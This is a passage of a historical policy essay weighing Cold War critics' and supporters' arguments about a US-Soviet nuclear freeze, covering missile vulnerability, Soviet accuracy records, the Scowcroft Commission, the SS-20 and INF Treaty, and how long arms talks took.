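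Some officials worried less about a surprise attack than about bolder Soviet behavior. General Lew Allen, then the Air Force chief of staff, told a closed Senate hearing that the vulnerability of American missiles might not tempt the Soviets to strike first. He feared that it would make them more "adventuresome and provocative" around the world, because the threshold of nuclear war would be higher. Feiveson and von Hippel observed that Allen, whom many considered a moderate, was arguing for keeping that threshold low. The United States had long relied on the threat of nuclear weapons where its conventional forces might be too weak, and that threat would be more believable if American weapons could attack Soviet forces instead of cities.

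Freeze supporters answered that too much of the American arsenal would survive for a first strike to make sense. Even the critics' assumptions support this. The Heritage Foundation expected a Soviet attack to destroy most American land-based missiles, most bombers and almost half of the missile submarines. That would leave more than 2,300 submarine warheads. By Heritage's formula, those warheads would have the force of about 370 one-megaton bombs, and any surviving bombers would add to that. The Federation of American Scientists thought 400 one-megaton bombs were enough to devastate either country.

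Critics could accept all this and still ask whether a president would retaliate, knowing that the Soviets would then attack American cities. But Soviet planners would have had to bet their country's survival on his not retaliating, after an attack he was unlikely to see as limited. Feiveson and von Hippel cited U.S. government estimates that a full Soviet strike on American missile, bomber and submarine bases would have killed between 24 and 45 million people.

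At the Federation of American Scientists hearing of September 1982, Frye asked Garwin whether there was an imbalance, and Garwin said he did not know why anyone would want to balance counterforce. He argued that if the United States attacked Soviet silos, the Soviets would launch their missiles before the American warheads arrived, aiming them at targets that did not require accuracy, and the warheads would hit empty silos. If the Soviets struck first, he said, the United States could also launch under attack, "if … we really care."

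He added that the government had never officially addressed a suggestion to convert the Trident I missiles on existing submarines into counterforce weapons instead of building the Trident II. He took this as proof that officials cared about the gap only as an argument for expensive new programs. His suspicion is plausible, but officials may have neglected the proposal for other reasons.

Reliance on launching under attack, which Garwin himself disliked, weakens his main argument. He told Frye that he did not want to push the Soviet Union into deciding within ten minutes whether to fire. A milder version of his argument holds, because an attacker cannot be sure the missiles will still be in their silos, even if the other side has no fixed plan to launch them early.

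### Equal forces can still be vulnerable

Critics who accepted parity worried about how the two forces would behave in a crisis. Suppose each country has 100 missiles in silos, and each missile carries ten warheads. The forces are equal, but either country could fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each of the other's silos, and destroy most of the other's 1,000 warheads using 200 of its own. In a crisis, each government would therefore have a reason to fire first and to fear that the other will.

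If each side instead has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, the forces are still equal, but an attacker has to use two missiles to destroy one, so it would disarm itself faster than its enemy. The objection therefore applied even if the two sides were equal, because the comprehensive freeze would have kept the many-warhead missiles and banned the small single-warhead missile, later nicknamed Midgetman, that American planners wanted to develop.

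Supporters' better reply was that most of the American programs a freeze would stop were not of this safer kind. Feiveson and von Hippel counted plans for more than 10,000 new warheads, and they expected each one to be able to destroy a Soviet silo. At least 1,000 would go on the MX and thousands more on the Trident II and cruise missiles. The 108 Pershing IIs could reach key targets in the western Soviet Union within ten minutes of launch. Most Soviet strategic warheads were in silos, Soviet bombers were not usually on alert, and only a small percentage of Soviet missile submarines were at sea at any time.

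Like Forsberg, they feared that the threatened side would plan to launch its missiles on warning. In a 1980 report to Congress, President Carter had already called this potentially the most destabilizing and dangerous response open to Soviet leaders. According to York, the short warning would leave the decision on the American side to an automatic device or to "a preprogrammed President" following orders that an analyst had written years before.

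Their total of 10,000 exaggerates the threat of surprise attack, since several thousand of the warheads were for cruise missiles, which fly slowly. But the concern about false warnings was well founded. Soviet early-warning satellites went into full operation in 1982, and in September 1983 they falsely reported an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error.

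The freeze was therefore better than a future with the MX and the Trident II but worse than one in which both countries moved to small, mobile missiles. The administration wanted the large missiles first. Nye's argument about dangerous and safer types of weapon supports an agreement that bans only the dangerous ones, and gives little support to modernization in general. Official appeals to stability also warrant some caution. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used competing ideas of strategic stability to justify competing arms-control agendas.

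### Defenses outside the freeze

Some critics thought the American position would get worse under Forsberg's freeze because it didn't restrict air defenses or submarine hunting. The most pessimistic of them, whom the National Academies identified as supporters of START, thought all three parts of the American force would eventually become vulnerable.

The argument was strongest for bombers. The Soviet Union had a dense nationwide air-defense network and was modernizing it, while the United States had almost no air defenses, so a freeze that left out air defenses would have helped only the Soviet Union. The best American answer was to arm bombers with long-range cruise missiles that they could fire from outside the defenses. By Feiveson and von Hippel's count, only 192 of these missiles were in service in 1982, and a freeze would have stopped the deployment of more. Freeze supporters expected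 better jamming to keep the old bombers effective. Garwin was not worried about a period of about five years, but he told the Federation of American Scientists panel that if defenses could grow without limit, the two sides might eventually have to consider restricting them.

Critics said that nobody could rule out a Soviet breakthrough in detecting American submarines, and that the Trident II's longer range would give the submarines more ocean to hide in. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces thought that searching the open ocean would remain difficult and that missile submarines would be highly survivable "for a long time." It also found that American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones and that the United States was ahead in anti-submarine warfare, although it believed that Moscow was giving both areas high priority.

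Feiveson and von Hippel wrote that American listening systems, attack submarines and aircraft were making Soviet missile submarines less secure, and that American missile submarines faced no comparable threat. If so, an agreement that left submarine hunting unrestricted would probably have favored the United States. To answer the critics, the 1983 House resolution would have restricted submarine hunting, giving up some of that advantage. No Soviet breakthrough of the kind the critics feared is publicly known to have occurred before the Cold War ended.

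One of the commission's worries about submarines did count against Forsberg's rules. A fleet of a few large submarines, each with around 200 warheads, would give an attacker a small number of very valuable targets, so the commission recommended research on smaller submarines. Under Forsberg's one-for-one rule, a navy could have built quieter submarines but could not have spread its missiles among more of them.

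### The Scowcroft Commission

Reagan appointed the commission in January 1983, after Congress balked at his plan for basing the MX. Its members were unanimous and included Haig and Woolsey, who had both opposed the freeze. Its senior counselors included Harold Brown and Kissinger.

The commission accepted the estimate that the Soviet Union probably had missiles numerous, accurate and powerful enough to destroy almost all 1,047 American silos using only part of its land-based force. But it argued that planners should not view the silos in isolation, because an attack on them would interfere with an attack on the bombers.

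A Soviet attack on both the bombers and the land-based missiles would have been hard to time, because missiles from submarines near the American coast would arrive much sooner than missiles from the Soviet Union. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that everything exploded at once, American bombers could take off as soon as the Soviet land-based missiles launched. If they fired everything together, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the president would have more than 15 minutes to launch the American land-based missiles before Soviet warheads reached them. The commission stressed that he would be acting on nuclear explosions on American soil instead of a warning that might be false. This resolves much of the difficulty with Garwin's reliance on launching under attack, at least for an attack that included the bomber bases.

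Podvig says that the report finally put the window of vulnerability to rest. It did dispel the fear of a disarming strike, but the commission still shared Allen's concern. It said that if only the Soviet Union could destroy the full range of hardened targets, the situation would be "extremely unstable over the long run" and might encourage Soviet leaders to threaten or begin a conventional or limited nuclear attack. It therefore recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos.

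For the longer term, the Scowcroft Commission proposed a single-warhead missile that could be ready in the early 1990s and would weigh about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. Reagan endorsed the commission's recommendations on April 19, 1983, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) called the small missile one of the most important recommendations and said that such a force would greatly improve deterrence if its basing was survivable.

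The argument for the small missile was that neither side should put many warheads in one vulnerable place, but the 100 proposed MX missiles would put 1,000 warheads in 100 silos. The commission defended the MX partly as an inducement to Soviet negotiators, and noted that 1,000 warheads would be too few to attack every Soviet silo. The report therefore supports both critics who said a freeze would block safer weapons and supporters who said the government was about to buy dangerous ones.

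### What Soviet records showed

Both sides of the freeze debate relied on American estimates of Soviet missiles. Feiveson and von Hippel, for example, repeated the Defense Department's belief that Moscow had or would soon have about 4,000 warheads able to destroy silos. Podvig compared such estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defense industry. The table gives accuracy as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller number means greater accuracy.

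| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first SS-17s, SS-18s and SS-19s | 470 meters, later 400 | 650–700 meters |
| Accuracy of improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 meters | 350–430 meters |
| Pressure the hardest silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | 1,500 |
| Land-based missile warheads | about 10,000 by 1988 (predicted) | 6,200–6,500 through the 1980s (planned) |

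The difference in accuracy greatly affects how many silos would survive an attack. Suppose two half-megaton warheads, from different missiles, are aimed at each of 1,000 American silos built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. Under the formula that Feiveson and von Hippel used, a warhead has to land within about 290 meters of its silo to destroy it. If 90 percent of the warheads arrive, about 135 silos survive at an accuracy of 220 meters, and about 470 survive at the SS-18's recorded accuracy of 370 meters.

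In 1985, American intelligence revised its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy from about 220 meters to about 390, well within the range in the Soviet records. The revision came two years after the Scowcroft report and the main votes on the freeze, and it did not by itself remove the estimated threat from the SS-18s.

Podvig concluded that the window of vulnerability never existed, and that in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier. His accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometers, but reaching American silos required 8,000 to 9,000. Accuracy at full range would probably have been worse, which would strengthen his conclusion. He also found that about 40 percent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, so the Soviet Union was more exposed to an American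 strike than Washington believed.

His conclusion about Soviet intentions is less certain. He found no sign in the documents that Moscow was seeking a first strike. Moscow worked hard on missiles that could launch during or after an attack, and it dropped a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. But better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles, and a government that wanted to fight a nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive an attack.

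The records also show that Moscow decided only in 1983 to develop the missiles that did reach an accuracy of 220 meters, a new SS-18 and the silo-based SS-24. It deployed them in the late 1980s. If the Soviets had complied, a comprehensive freeze that took effect in the mid-1980s would have stopped both missiles and left American silos safer than they turned out to be.

A freeze would also have stopped the Topol, or SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead that the Soviet Union first tested in 1983. It had 288 in service by 1990. Critics who accepted parity had wanted a freeze to allow this sort of replacement, and the Topol shows that they were right about the drawback of a complete ban on new missiles. The United States deployed 50 MX missiles in silos and canceled its own small missile in 1992. It eventually moved to single-warhead land-based missiles by retiring the MX and removing the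 extra warheads from its Minuteman IIIs, which it finished doing in 2014. A freeze followed by reductions would have permitted both steps.

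## Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe

Critics of the freeze could point to an imbalance in Europe without relying on disputed estimates of missile accuracy. In mid-1982 the Soviet Union had about 315 SS-20 missiles deployed. The American missiles NATO had chosen in response were still in development, and none would arrive before late 1983. A comprehensive freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and prevented the American ones from being deployed.

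### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of 1979

Soviet missiles had threatened Western Europe since the late 1950s. In a Congressional Research Service report, *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons*, Gellner (1982) described the older SS-4 and SS-5 as fixed missiles with one-megaton warheads that might miss by a mile or more. At their peak there were about 700. In 1977 the Soviet Union began replacing them with the SS-20, which had a range of about 3,000 miles and carried three 150-kiloton warheads that could hit separate targets. Estimates of its accuracy ranged from 440 to 1,200 feet. The SS-20 was also mobile, and its crews could reload the launcher.

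In October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a London speech that parity between the superpowers' strategic forces made military imbalances within Europe more dangerous. If each superpower could destroy the other, an American president might not risk his own cities to defend German ones.

NATO responded on December 12, 1979, with a "dual-track" decision. The United States would station 572 single-warhead missiles in Western Europe starting in late 1983, and would meanwhile negotiate with the Soviet Union to limit such missiles on both sides. The 572 included 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles with a range of about 1,000 miles, which would all go to West Germany. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, which were much slower but could fly about 1,500 miles. Britain would take 160 of them, Italy 112, West Germany 96, and Belgium and the Netherlands 48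 each.

European governments mainly wanted to tie American strategic forces to their own defense. If the United States fired a missile from Germany at Soviet territory, Moscow would probably retaliate against the United States, so Soviet leaders could not expect to confine a nuclear war to Europe. According to Gellner, some American officials cared less about offsetting the SS-20 than about gaining a new way to strike military targets in the Soviet Union, and they wanted considerably more than 572 missiles.

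The first two rows below use figures that Gellner reported. The third uses later American counts, and the last uses the two governments' declarations under the 1987 treaty.

| | SS-20s | SS-4s and SS-5s | Pershing IIs and American cruise missiles in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 250 | 350 | 0 |
| Mid-1982 | about 315 | 300–350 | 0 |
| Early 1984 | 378 | 224 | about 40 |
| November 1987 | 405 | 65 | 429 |

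Critics argued that "some 600" Soviet intermediate-range missiles could strike American allies and that the United States had nothing comparable, according to the National Academies' summary of their case. The total was about right throughout the debate, but the mix of missiles changed. In 1981 more than half were old SS-4s and SS-5s. By 1984 most were SS-20s, so the number of warheads had risen from about 1,100 to more than 1,350.

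The figure of 600 also included SS-20s in Asia. Analysts often reported in 1982 that about 100 SS-20s were aimed at China, and that another 100 in western Siberia could be aimed at either China or Europe. The phrase "American allies" was accurate, since the allies included Japan, but 600 was about 100 too high as a count of missiles facing NATO.

Critics of the freeze usually left out one of its benefits. The same table shows that the Soviet Union deployed about 90 more SS-20s, with 270 warheads, between mid-1982 and the treaty. A freeze that both sides obeyed would have prevented this and stopped Moscow from replacing its remaining SS-4s with better missiles.

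To show that a freeze would have harmed NATO, critics had to establish that the imbalance mattered, that no other Western force made up for it, and that the SS-20s would stay unless NATO went ahead with its own missiles.

### How much the SS-20 changed

The military case for NATO's new missiles rested on its doctrine of flexible response, which required the alliance to be able to meet a Soviet attack at any level. NATO's bombers were aging, and without new missiles the alliance might have been unable to match a Soviet escalation to intermediate-range strikes. Gellner thought Soviet commanders might also be more inclined to use the SS-20 than the older missiles, because it could hit military targets with less damage to the surroundings.

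Soviet officials replied that they were scrapping old missiles as the new ones arrived, and that the total explosive yield was falling. This was true but incomplete. By the equivalent-megatonnage formula that the Heritage Foundation used for strategic forces, the three warheads of an SS-20 could destroy about 15 percent less city area than the single warhead of an SS-4. The SS-20 added little to the threat that Soviet missiles had posed to Western European cities for 20 years. It added more to the threat to airfields, ports and weapons depots, where accuracy and the number of warheads mattered more.

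The American Interest's *The INF Treaty Was Built on Fantasy but It Was Useful Fantasy* (2019) traced Washington's alarm about the SS-20 to "Cold War theology." In this account, the underlying worry was that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe and that NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons against them was hard to believe. That worry existed before the SS-20 and would have remained without it.

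The political case was stronger. European governments feared that Moscow would exploit doubts about the American commitment and "blackmail" them in a crisis, though most did not expect an attack. Freeze supporters answered that European security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers, which a freeze would preserve. This did not address Schmidt's argument that parity itself had made the American guarantee doubtful.

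But missiles in Germany would not obviously have removed the doubt. An American president would have had to order their launch, and Gellner pointed out that the consequences for the United States would be the same as if he had fired missiles from Montana. Why would he be more willing to fire them from Germany? Perhaps because a Soviet invasion might have overrun the missiles and so forced an early decision. Gellner's own answer was that many Europeans felt better protected by missiles they could see, although the large demonstrations against the missiles showed that many others did not.

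By 1982 NATO had also publicly committed to deploy. In 1978 Carter had postponed the neutron bomb after Schmidt had spent political capital supporting it. An American president who accepted a freeze would have had to persuade European governments that this was not another reversal. The argument has force even if the missiles were militarily unnecessary, but it would have been much weaker if those governments had asked for the freeze themselves.

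### Other Western forces

The claim that there were "no comparable U.S. systems" was accurate only for American land-based missiles. Britain had 64 Polaris missiles on submarines, and France had 80 missiles on submarines and 18 on land. All 162 could reach Soviet territory, and both countries also had bombers.

NATO also had two or three American Poseidon submarines available for its targets. Together they carried 32 to 48 missiles with about ten warheads each, or roughly 320 to 480 warheads. Neither superpower counted these weapons in the European balance because both had already treated them as strategic in SALT. The United States also had 164 F-111 bombers available for use in Europe.

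The two governments compiled very different totals from all this:

| | NATO | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet count | 986 | 975 |
| American count | 560 | 3,825 |

The Soviet count included British, French and West German weapons, while the American count included only American aircraft on the Western side. Of the 3,825 Soviet systems, 2,700 were fighter-bombers. Gellner noted that the United States seemed to count every Soviet fighter-bomber of certain nuclear-capable models but left out many of its own, including the F-16. Reagan's claim of a six-to-one Soviet advantage depended heavily on that choice. The Soviet claim of a balance was also misleading, because it counted an aging bomber and an SS-20 with three warheads as one unit each.

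American officials refused to count the British and French forces, arguing that these were independent and that the United States could not negotiate about them. They were right that the United States could not negotiate about them, but the claim of independence was less convincing for Britain, which had formally assigned its Polaris submarines to NATO except when its supreme national interests were at stake. Gellner thought the Soviet Union had a reasonable security interest in having both forces taken into account in some way.

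West Germans had reason to doubt that a British or French leader would use these weapons to defend them, because each country needed its small force to protect itself. The Poseidon warheads are harder for critics to dismiss, because they were American, could reach the Soviet Union, and were much harder to find than a missile launcher in Germany. U.S. officials conceded that the new missiles would be aimed at some of the same targets as American intercontinental missiles. NATO could therefore already destroy those targets, but it lacked a weapon on European soil whose use Moscow would find easier to believe.

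### Leverage and warning time

The critics' main argument was that a freeze would weaken the Soviet Union's incentive to negotiate. In February 1982 Rostow told Congress that unless the United States clearly intended to deploy, "the Soviets would have no incentive to negotiate seriously." A freeze would have given Moscow what it most wanted, the cancellation of the American missiles, and left the SS-20s for later talks. The Heritage Foundation similarly argued that a freeze would give the Soviet Union little reason to negotiate cuts in its heavy strategic missiles.

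Paul Warnke agreed with Rostow about the leverage, although he supported the freeze. He thought the Soviets were very much afraid of the Pershing II and the cruise missiles, and noted how hard they had tried to restrict such weapons in SALT II. He therefore expected negotiators could get close to eliminating missiles of this range on both sides. But the comprehensive freeze would have removed the threat his forecast depended on. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution he had endorsed left the timing open, so he could have supported it and still wanted a deal on Europe first.

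Many NATO officials doubted that Moscow would trade more than 600 existing missiles for 572 that did not yet exist, especially since Belgium and the Netherlands were hesitating to accept their share. Others thought the Soviet Union could accept larger cuts without facing a new threat, as it had in SALT II. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because SALT II would have let Moscow choose to retire its oldest weapons.

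Freeze supporters objected to the Pershing II because its flight time was only five to eight minutes and Soviet officials feared that the United States would use it to destroy command centers at the start of a wider attack. Warnke thought the missile useful for much the same reason. Gellner replied that 108 missiles could not disarm the Soviet Union, since most of its intercontinental missile silos were out of range. This addresses the fear of a complete first strike, but an attack on command centers would have needed far fewer missiles. The missile's reported range fell just short of Moscow, though Soviet planners had little reason to trust an American figure.

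The cruise missiles were less alarming because they flew at about the speed of an airliner, which would have given Soviet defenses time to react. If leverage came from Soviet fear, the missile that was most dangerous in a crisis was also the most useful in the negotiations. Critics of the freeze seldom treated that danger as a drawback, and supporters seldom admitted that the missile might help to get rid of the SS-20s.

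### Brezhnev's moratorium

Brezhnev had been proposing a joint halt to deployments in Europe since 1979. NATO objected that this would block its own missiles while leaving in place the SS-20s already deployed, more than 200 by 1981. In February 1982 Moscow also proposed reducing each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft by 1990. British and French weapons would have used up about 250 of NATO's 300.

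On March 16, 1982, six days after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying medium-range weapons in its European territory. Later statements made clear that he meant only SS-20s. He also promised to dismantle some missiles that year. The moratorium would last until the two sides reached an agreement or the United States began "practical preparations" to deploy its own missiles.

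The White House called Brezhnev's proposed moratorium "neither unilateral nor a moratorium." It depended on NATO not carrying out its 1979 decision, and it did not cover Soviet Asia, from which some SS-20s could still hit Western Europe. On May 18 Brezhnev partly addressed the second objection by promising not to add missiles east of the Urals within range of Western Europe.

The two governments disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. On June 30 Richard Burt said in Brussels that work was continuing on SS-20 sites begun before the announcement, and that the Soviets had completed two of them in the western Soviet Union. They had not started any new sites since March, but Burt called the Soviet statements misleading. TASS, the Soviet news agency, responded that Burt "knows he is lying."

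Both sides may have been describing the same construction. The Soviet Union had kept its promise if the moratorium applied only to new sites, but had probably broken it if the moratorium barred more missiles from entering service. Later American counts suggest that the Soviet Union finished the construction it had begun in the west and then stopped building there. American officials put the number of SS-20s within range of Europe at 243 from the end of 1982 until early 1984, while the number in Asia rose from 90 to 135.

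A negotiated freeze could have avoided this quarrel by specifying what each side should do with half-built bases. It would also have covered missiles in Asia and missile production. But however it was drafted, it would have had the same effect on NATO's missiles as the moratorium Brezhnev wanted NATO to join.

### From the zero option to the treaty

On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option," offering to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s, wherever they were. Rostow told Congress that a complete ban "should ease the verification problem," and Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation, said that the ban would have to include production and testing. Freeze supporters also argued that a total halt to all nuclear weapons would ease verification, but the administration rejected that argument.

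Few specialists expected Moscow to accept. Gellner thought it unreasonable to expect the Soviet Union to give up missiles aimed at China while China kept its own. He considered several explanations for such an extreme offer. The offer might have been a hard opening position, or a way to satisfy European opinion while the talks failed. The administration might also have believed that Moscow would make no major concessions until the American missiles began to arrive.

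In July 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, with 300 cruise missiles on the American launchers and 75 SS-20s on the Soviet ones. The United States would give up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected the compromise. That December Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles, if the United States deployed no new missiles there.

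These episodes support part of the leverage argument, because the planned deployment brought a Soviet offer to remove about a third of the SS-20s facing Europe before any American missile had arrived. The episodes also show that the administration turned down alternatives to both full deployment and a freeze.

The first American missiles reached Britain and West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Andropov ended the moratorium and announced that shorter-range missiles would go to East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader.

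The new talks also covered strategic weapons and missile defenses. The Heritage Foundation had warned in 1982 that merging the European and strategic negotiations would make a worthwhile agreement much less likely. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but Gorbachev would not sign a deal without limits on American missile defenses. He dropped that condition in February 1987. In July he agreed to eliminate the missiles in Asia too, even though China would give up nothing. The treaty left out the British and French forces, as the United States had always insisted.

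Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987. According to Brookings (2016), the treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Within three years of its entry into force, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, but more than half of the total was shorter-range missiles that had been a secondary issue in 1982. The American total included 234 Pershing IIs and 443 ground-launched cruise missiles. Neither side had to destroy the nuclear material in the warheads.

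### Why Moscow agreed

Nelson and Anderson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, called the agreement a triumph of American and NATO deterrence and diplomacy, which they credited with bringing Moscow to the negotiating table. The historian Jeffrey Herf made this case more fully in *War by Other Means* (1991). He argued that the Soviet Union had tried to use West German opposition to the missiles to divide NATO, and that the Bonn government defeated this attempt by deploying the missiles anyway. The treaty's terms fit this view, since they were close to what Reagan had proposed six years earlier. Gorbachev later compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head.

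The timing fits less well with the view that the American missiles forced the Soviet Union to concede. For more than a year after they arrived, the Soviet government made no comparable concession and went on adding SS-20s. Its position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that "peace through strength" could not explain the result without Gorbachev's rethinking of Soviet security. Gorbachev also made large concessions where no new Western weapon was forcing him to. In December 1988, for example, he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking NATO for anything in return.

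American diplomacy changed as well. The historian Stephan Kieninger emphasized George Shultz's step-by-step efforts to re-engage Moscow after he replaced Haig as secretary of state in July 1982. Shultz expected that solving small problems would make large ones easier to solve. Deploying the missiles was compatible with engaging Moscow, so evidence that Shultz's patience helped doesn't show that the missiles were unnecessary.

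Lawrence Wittner gave much of the credit to the antinuclear movement, which he thought had pushed Reagan toward the zero option and had influenced Gorbachev. The claim about Reagan is plausible, since West German Social Democrats had discussed a "zero solution" before he proposed one, and his version was partly an appeal to European opinion. But the demonstrators wanted NATO to cancel its missiles without waiting for a deal. In 1982 and 1983 they gave Soviet leaders a reason to hold out, because public opposition might have stopped the deployment without Soviet concessions.

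The deployment probably shaped the treaty but was not enough to produce it. Gorbachev could tell his generals that giving up the SS-20 would get rid of the Pershing II, a trade he could not have offered them under a freeze. He might have removed the SS-20s anyway, as part of his general reductions or to save money. He might also have kept them, since China still had missiles and NATO would have had less to offer in return. The history of the treaty cannot show which, because a freeze in 1982 would have changed relations between the United States and the Soviet Union long before he took office.

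It also cannot show whether the deployment was worth the risk. Soviet fears of a surprise attack were high in the autumn of 1983, just before the missiles arrived. In 1990 a review by the president's intelligence advisers concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger" that year, though historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The Pershing IIs then remained in West Germany for several years without being tested by a crisis. Critics of the freeze could reasonably say that the danger never came to pass, but a few years of peace are weak evidence about a risk that might have been one in a hundred.

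## Whether the freeze distracted from negotiated reductions

Critics made the leverage argument about long-range weapons too, and many of them added that a freeze would get in the way of reductions. One claim was that Moscow would lose its incentive to reduce once it had a freeze. Another was that such a broad agreement would take years to negotiate while both sides kept building weapons. Supporters of SALT also feared that the campaign would draw attention away from more limited agreements that were nearly finished. These claims need separate answers, since a freeze that also required reductions would have preserved Moscow's incentive but taken even longer to negotiate.

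### The incentive to reduce

Rowny said that a freeze while the Soviet Union was ahead would remove its incentive to reduce "to equal levels." Haig made much the same argument to a Senate committee in March 1982. This argument assumes that Moscow would accept cuts mainly to stop new American weapons, that it was content with the forces it already had, and that the United States would give up some new weapons in exchange.

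The Federation of American Scientists quoted a *Washington Post* reader's reply that a freeze was offered in return for a freeze, and reductions in return for reductions. This is a good answer if Moscow wanted American reductions for their own sake. But Rowny wanted the Soviet Union to cut more than the United States did, which would have required Washington to offer something besides matching cuts. The Federation accepted the point and said that only Rowny and others in Reagan's camp wanted such one-sided reductions.

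In *The Freeze Debate Heats Up* (March 1982), Steven Miller, an arms-control specialist at Harvard, questioned the assumption about Soviet motives. He suggested that Moscow might also want reductions because its forces were so expensive, because serious talks would help its standing in Western Europe, or because it feared nuclear war as the West did. He added that a mutual freeze would deprive Moscow of leverage too, since its own production would stop. He did not dismiss the administration's argument, but he thought it far from certain.

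The assumption about American concessions was also doubtful. In Europe, Reagan had offered to cancel his new missiles, but he made no such offer on strategic weapons. The START proposal of May 1982 would have reduced each side to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, a cut of about a third, according to *The Limits of Arm Control*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Asman 1983). The United States could still have deployed the MX and the Trident II within that limit. By agreeing, the Soviet Union could have restricted the number of these missiles but not prevented the deployment of either, so it had less to gain than in Europe.

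Soviet negotiators at START offered to reduce each side to 1,800 missile launchers and bombers, down from about 2,500 for the Soviet Union, provided that the United States put no new missiles in Europe. The condition suggests that Rowny was right about how much Moscow wanted to stop American weapons. But the offer also shows that Moscow was open to reducing its existing forces. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. No new American weapon forced Gorbachev to make those cuts, but his government was close to collapse, so his decision is weak evidence of what Brezhnev would have done.

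Some supporters came close to admitting that a freeze could not last without reductions. At the Federation of American Scientists hearing in March 1983, Paine told Hyland that reductions were desirable but not mandatory, then conceded that, politically, the arms race "either has to be going up or going down." In his own outline, reductions began as soon as the freeze took effect. In 1982 the Federation had suggested that each side give up an agreed percentage of its weapons every year, perhaps 5 or 7 percent, and choose which ones. At 7 percent, an arsenal would shrink by about half in ten years. But equal percentages would have kept the same ratio between the two forces, so this plan could not satisfy anyone who thought the United States was behind.

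### How long the talks would take

Miller predicted that working out the content of a freeze would involve "a process as long and tangled as SALT." Neidle, the test-ban negotiator, shared the freeze's goals but had considerable doubts about how long a comprehensive agreement would take. Earlier and later negotiations give some idea:

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
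| Limited test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6 years 7 months |
| Comprehensive test ban (three-power talks) | October 1977 | No treaty | Ended after 3 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years 1 month |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | About a year |

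The objection that a freeze would take too long to negotiate counts against it only if something at least as useful could have been negotiated faster. Hyland asked von Hippel why the two governments should spend a year arguing about a freeze when they could spend it negotiating a reduction, even one smaller than Reagan had proposed. Von Hippel answered that verification would take up the time under any agreement. START, the reduction Reagan preferred, took nine years to negotiate, and during that time both sides deployed missiles that a freeze would have stopped.

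Harold Jacobson explained in *The Crisis in Arms Control* (1984) that reductions are slow to negotiate because countries build different kinds of forces, so negotiators have to decide how many weapons of one kind are worth giving up for another. In 1977 Carter proposed ceilings that would have cut Soviet strategic launchers by almost 25 percent and American ones by less than 5 percent, and Moscow refused. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground avoided this problem because it only restricted testing and didn't require anyone to give up existing weapons.

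According to the National Academies, freeze supporters also argued that a total halt would have fewer permitted activities to define than a limited agreement, which has to define them with great care. For example, the SALT II negotiators argued at length over whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber, because heavy bombers counted against the limits. The answer would have mattered much less if both sides had stopped building nuclear bombers of every kind. Supporters noted, too, that the SALT II and test-ban negotiators had already settled many elements of a freeze.

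Critics replied that the Backfire was a mild case compared with the fighter-bombers, and no existing text dealt with warhead production.

The 1963 test-ban treaty supports both arguments. American, British and Soviet negotiators had failed for nearly five years to agree on how to police a ban on all tests. In July 1963 they left out underground tests and finished the text in ten days. Negotiators can therefore agree on a halt very quickly if they all accept omitting the hardest part, but this favors a partial freeze over Forsberg's comprehensive one. New START supports the claim that reusing old texts saves time, because its negotiators could adapt definitions and inspection rules from the 1991 treaty.

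To stop weapons from being built during the talks, supporters of the freeze favored the kind of moratorium Stone had proposed. In May 1982 Brezhnev called for a freeze on strategic weapons "as soon as the talks begin." Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, answered that the United States was behind, and that a freeze might therefore tempt Moscow to try nuclear blackmail or even a first strike. Anyone who believed this would have rejected a freeze however quickly it could be negotiated, so the objection about negotiating time mattered mainly to critics who accepted that the two sides were at parity.

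### SALT II as the nearer option

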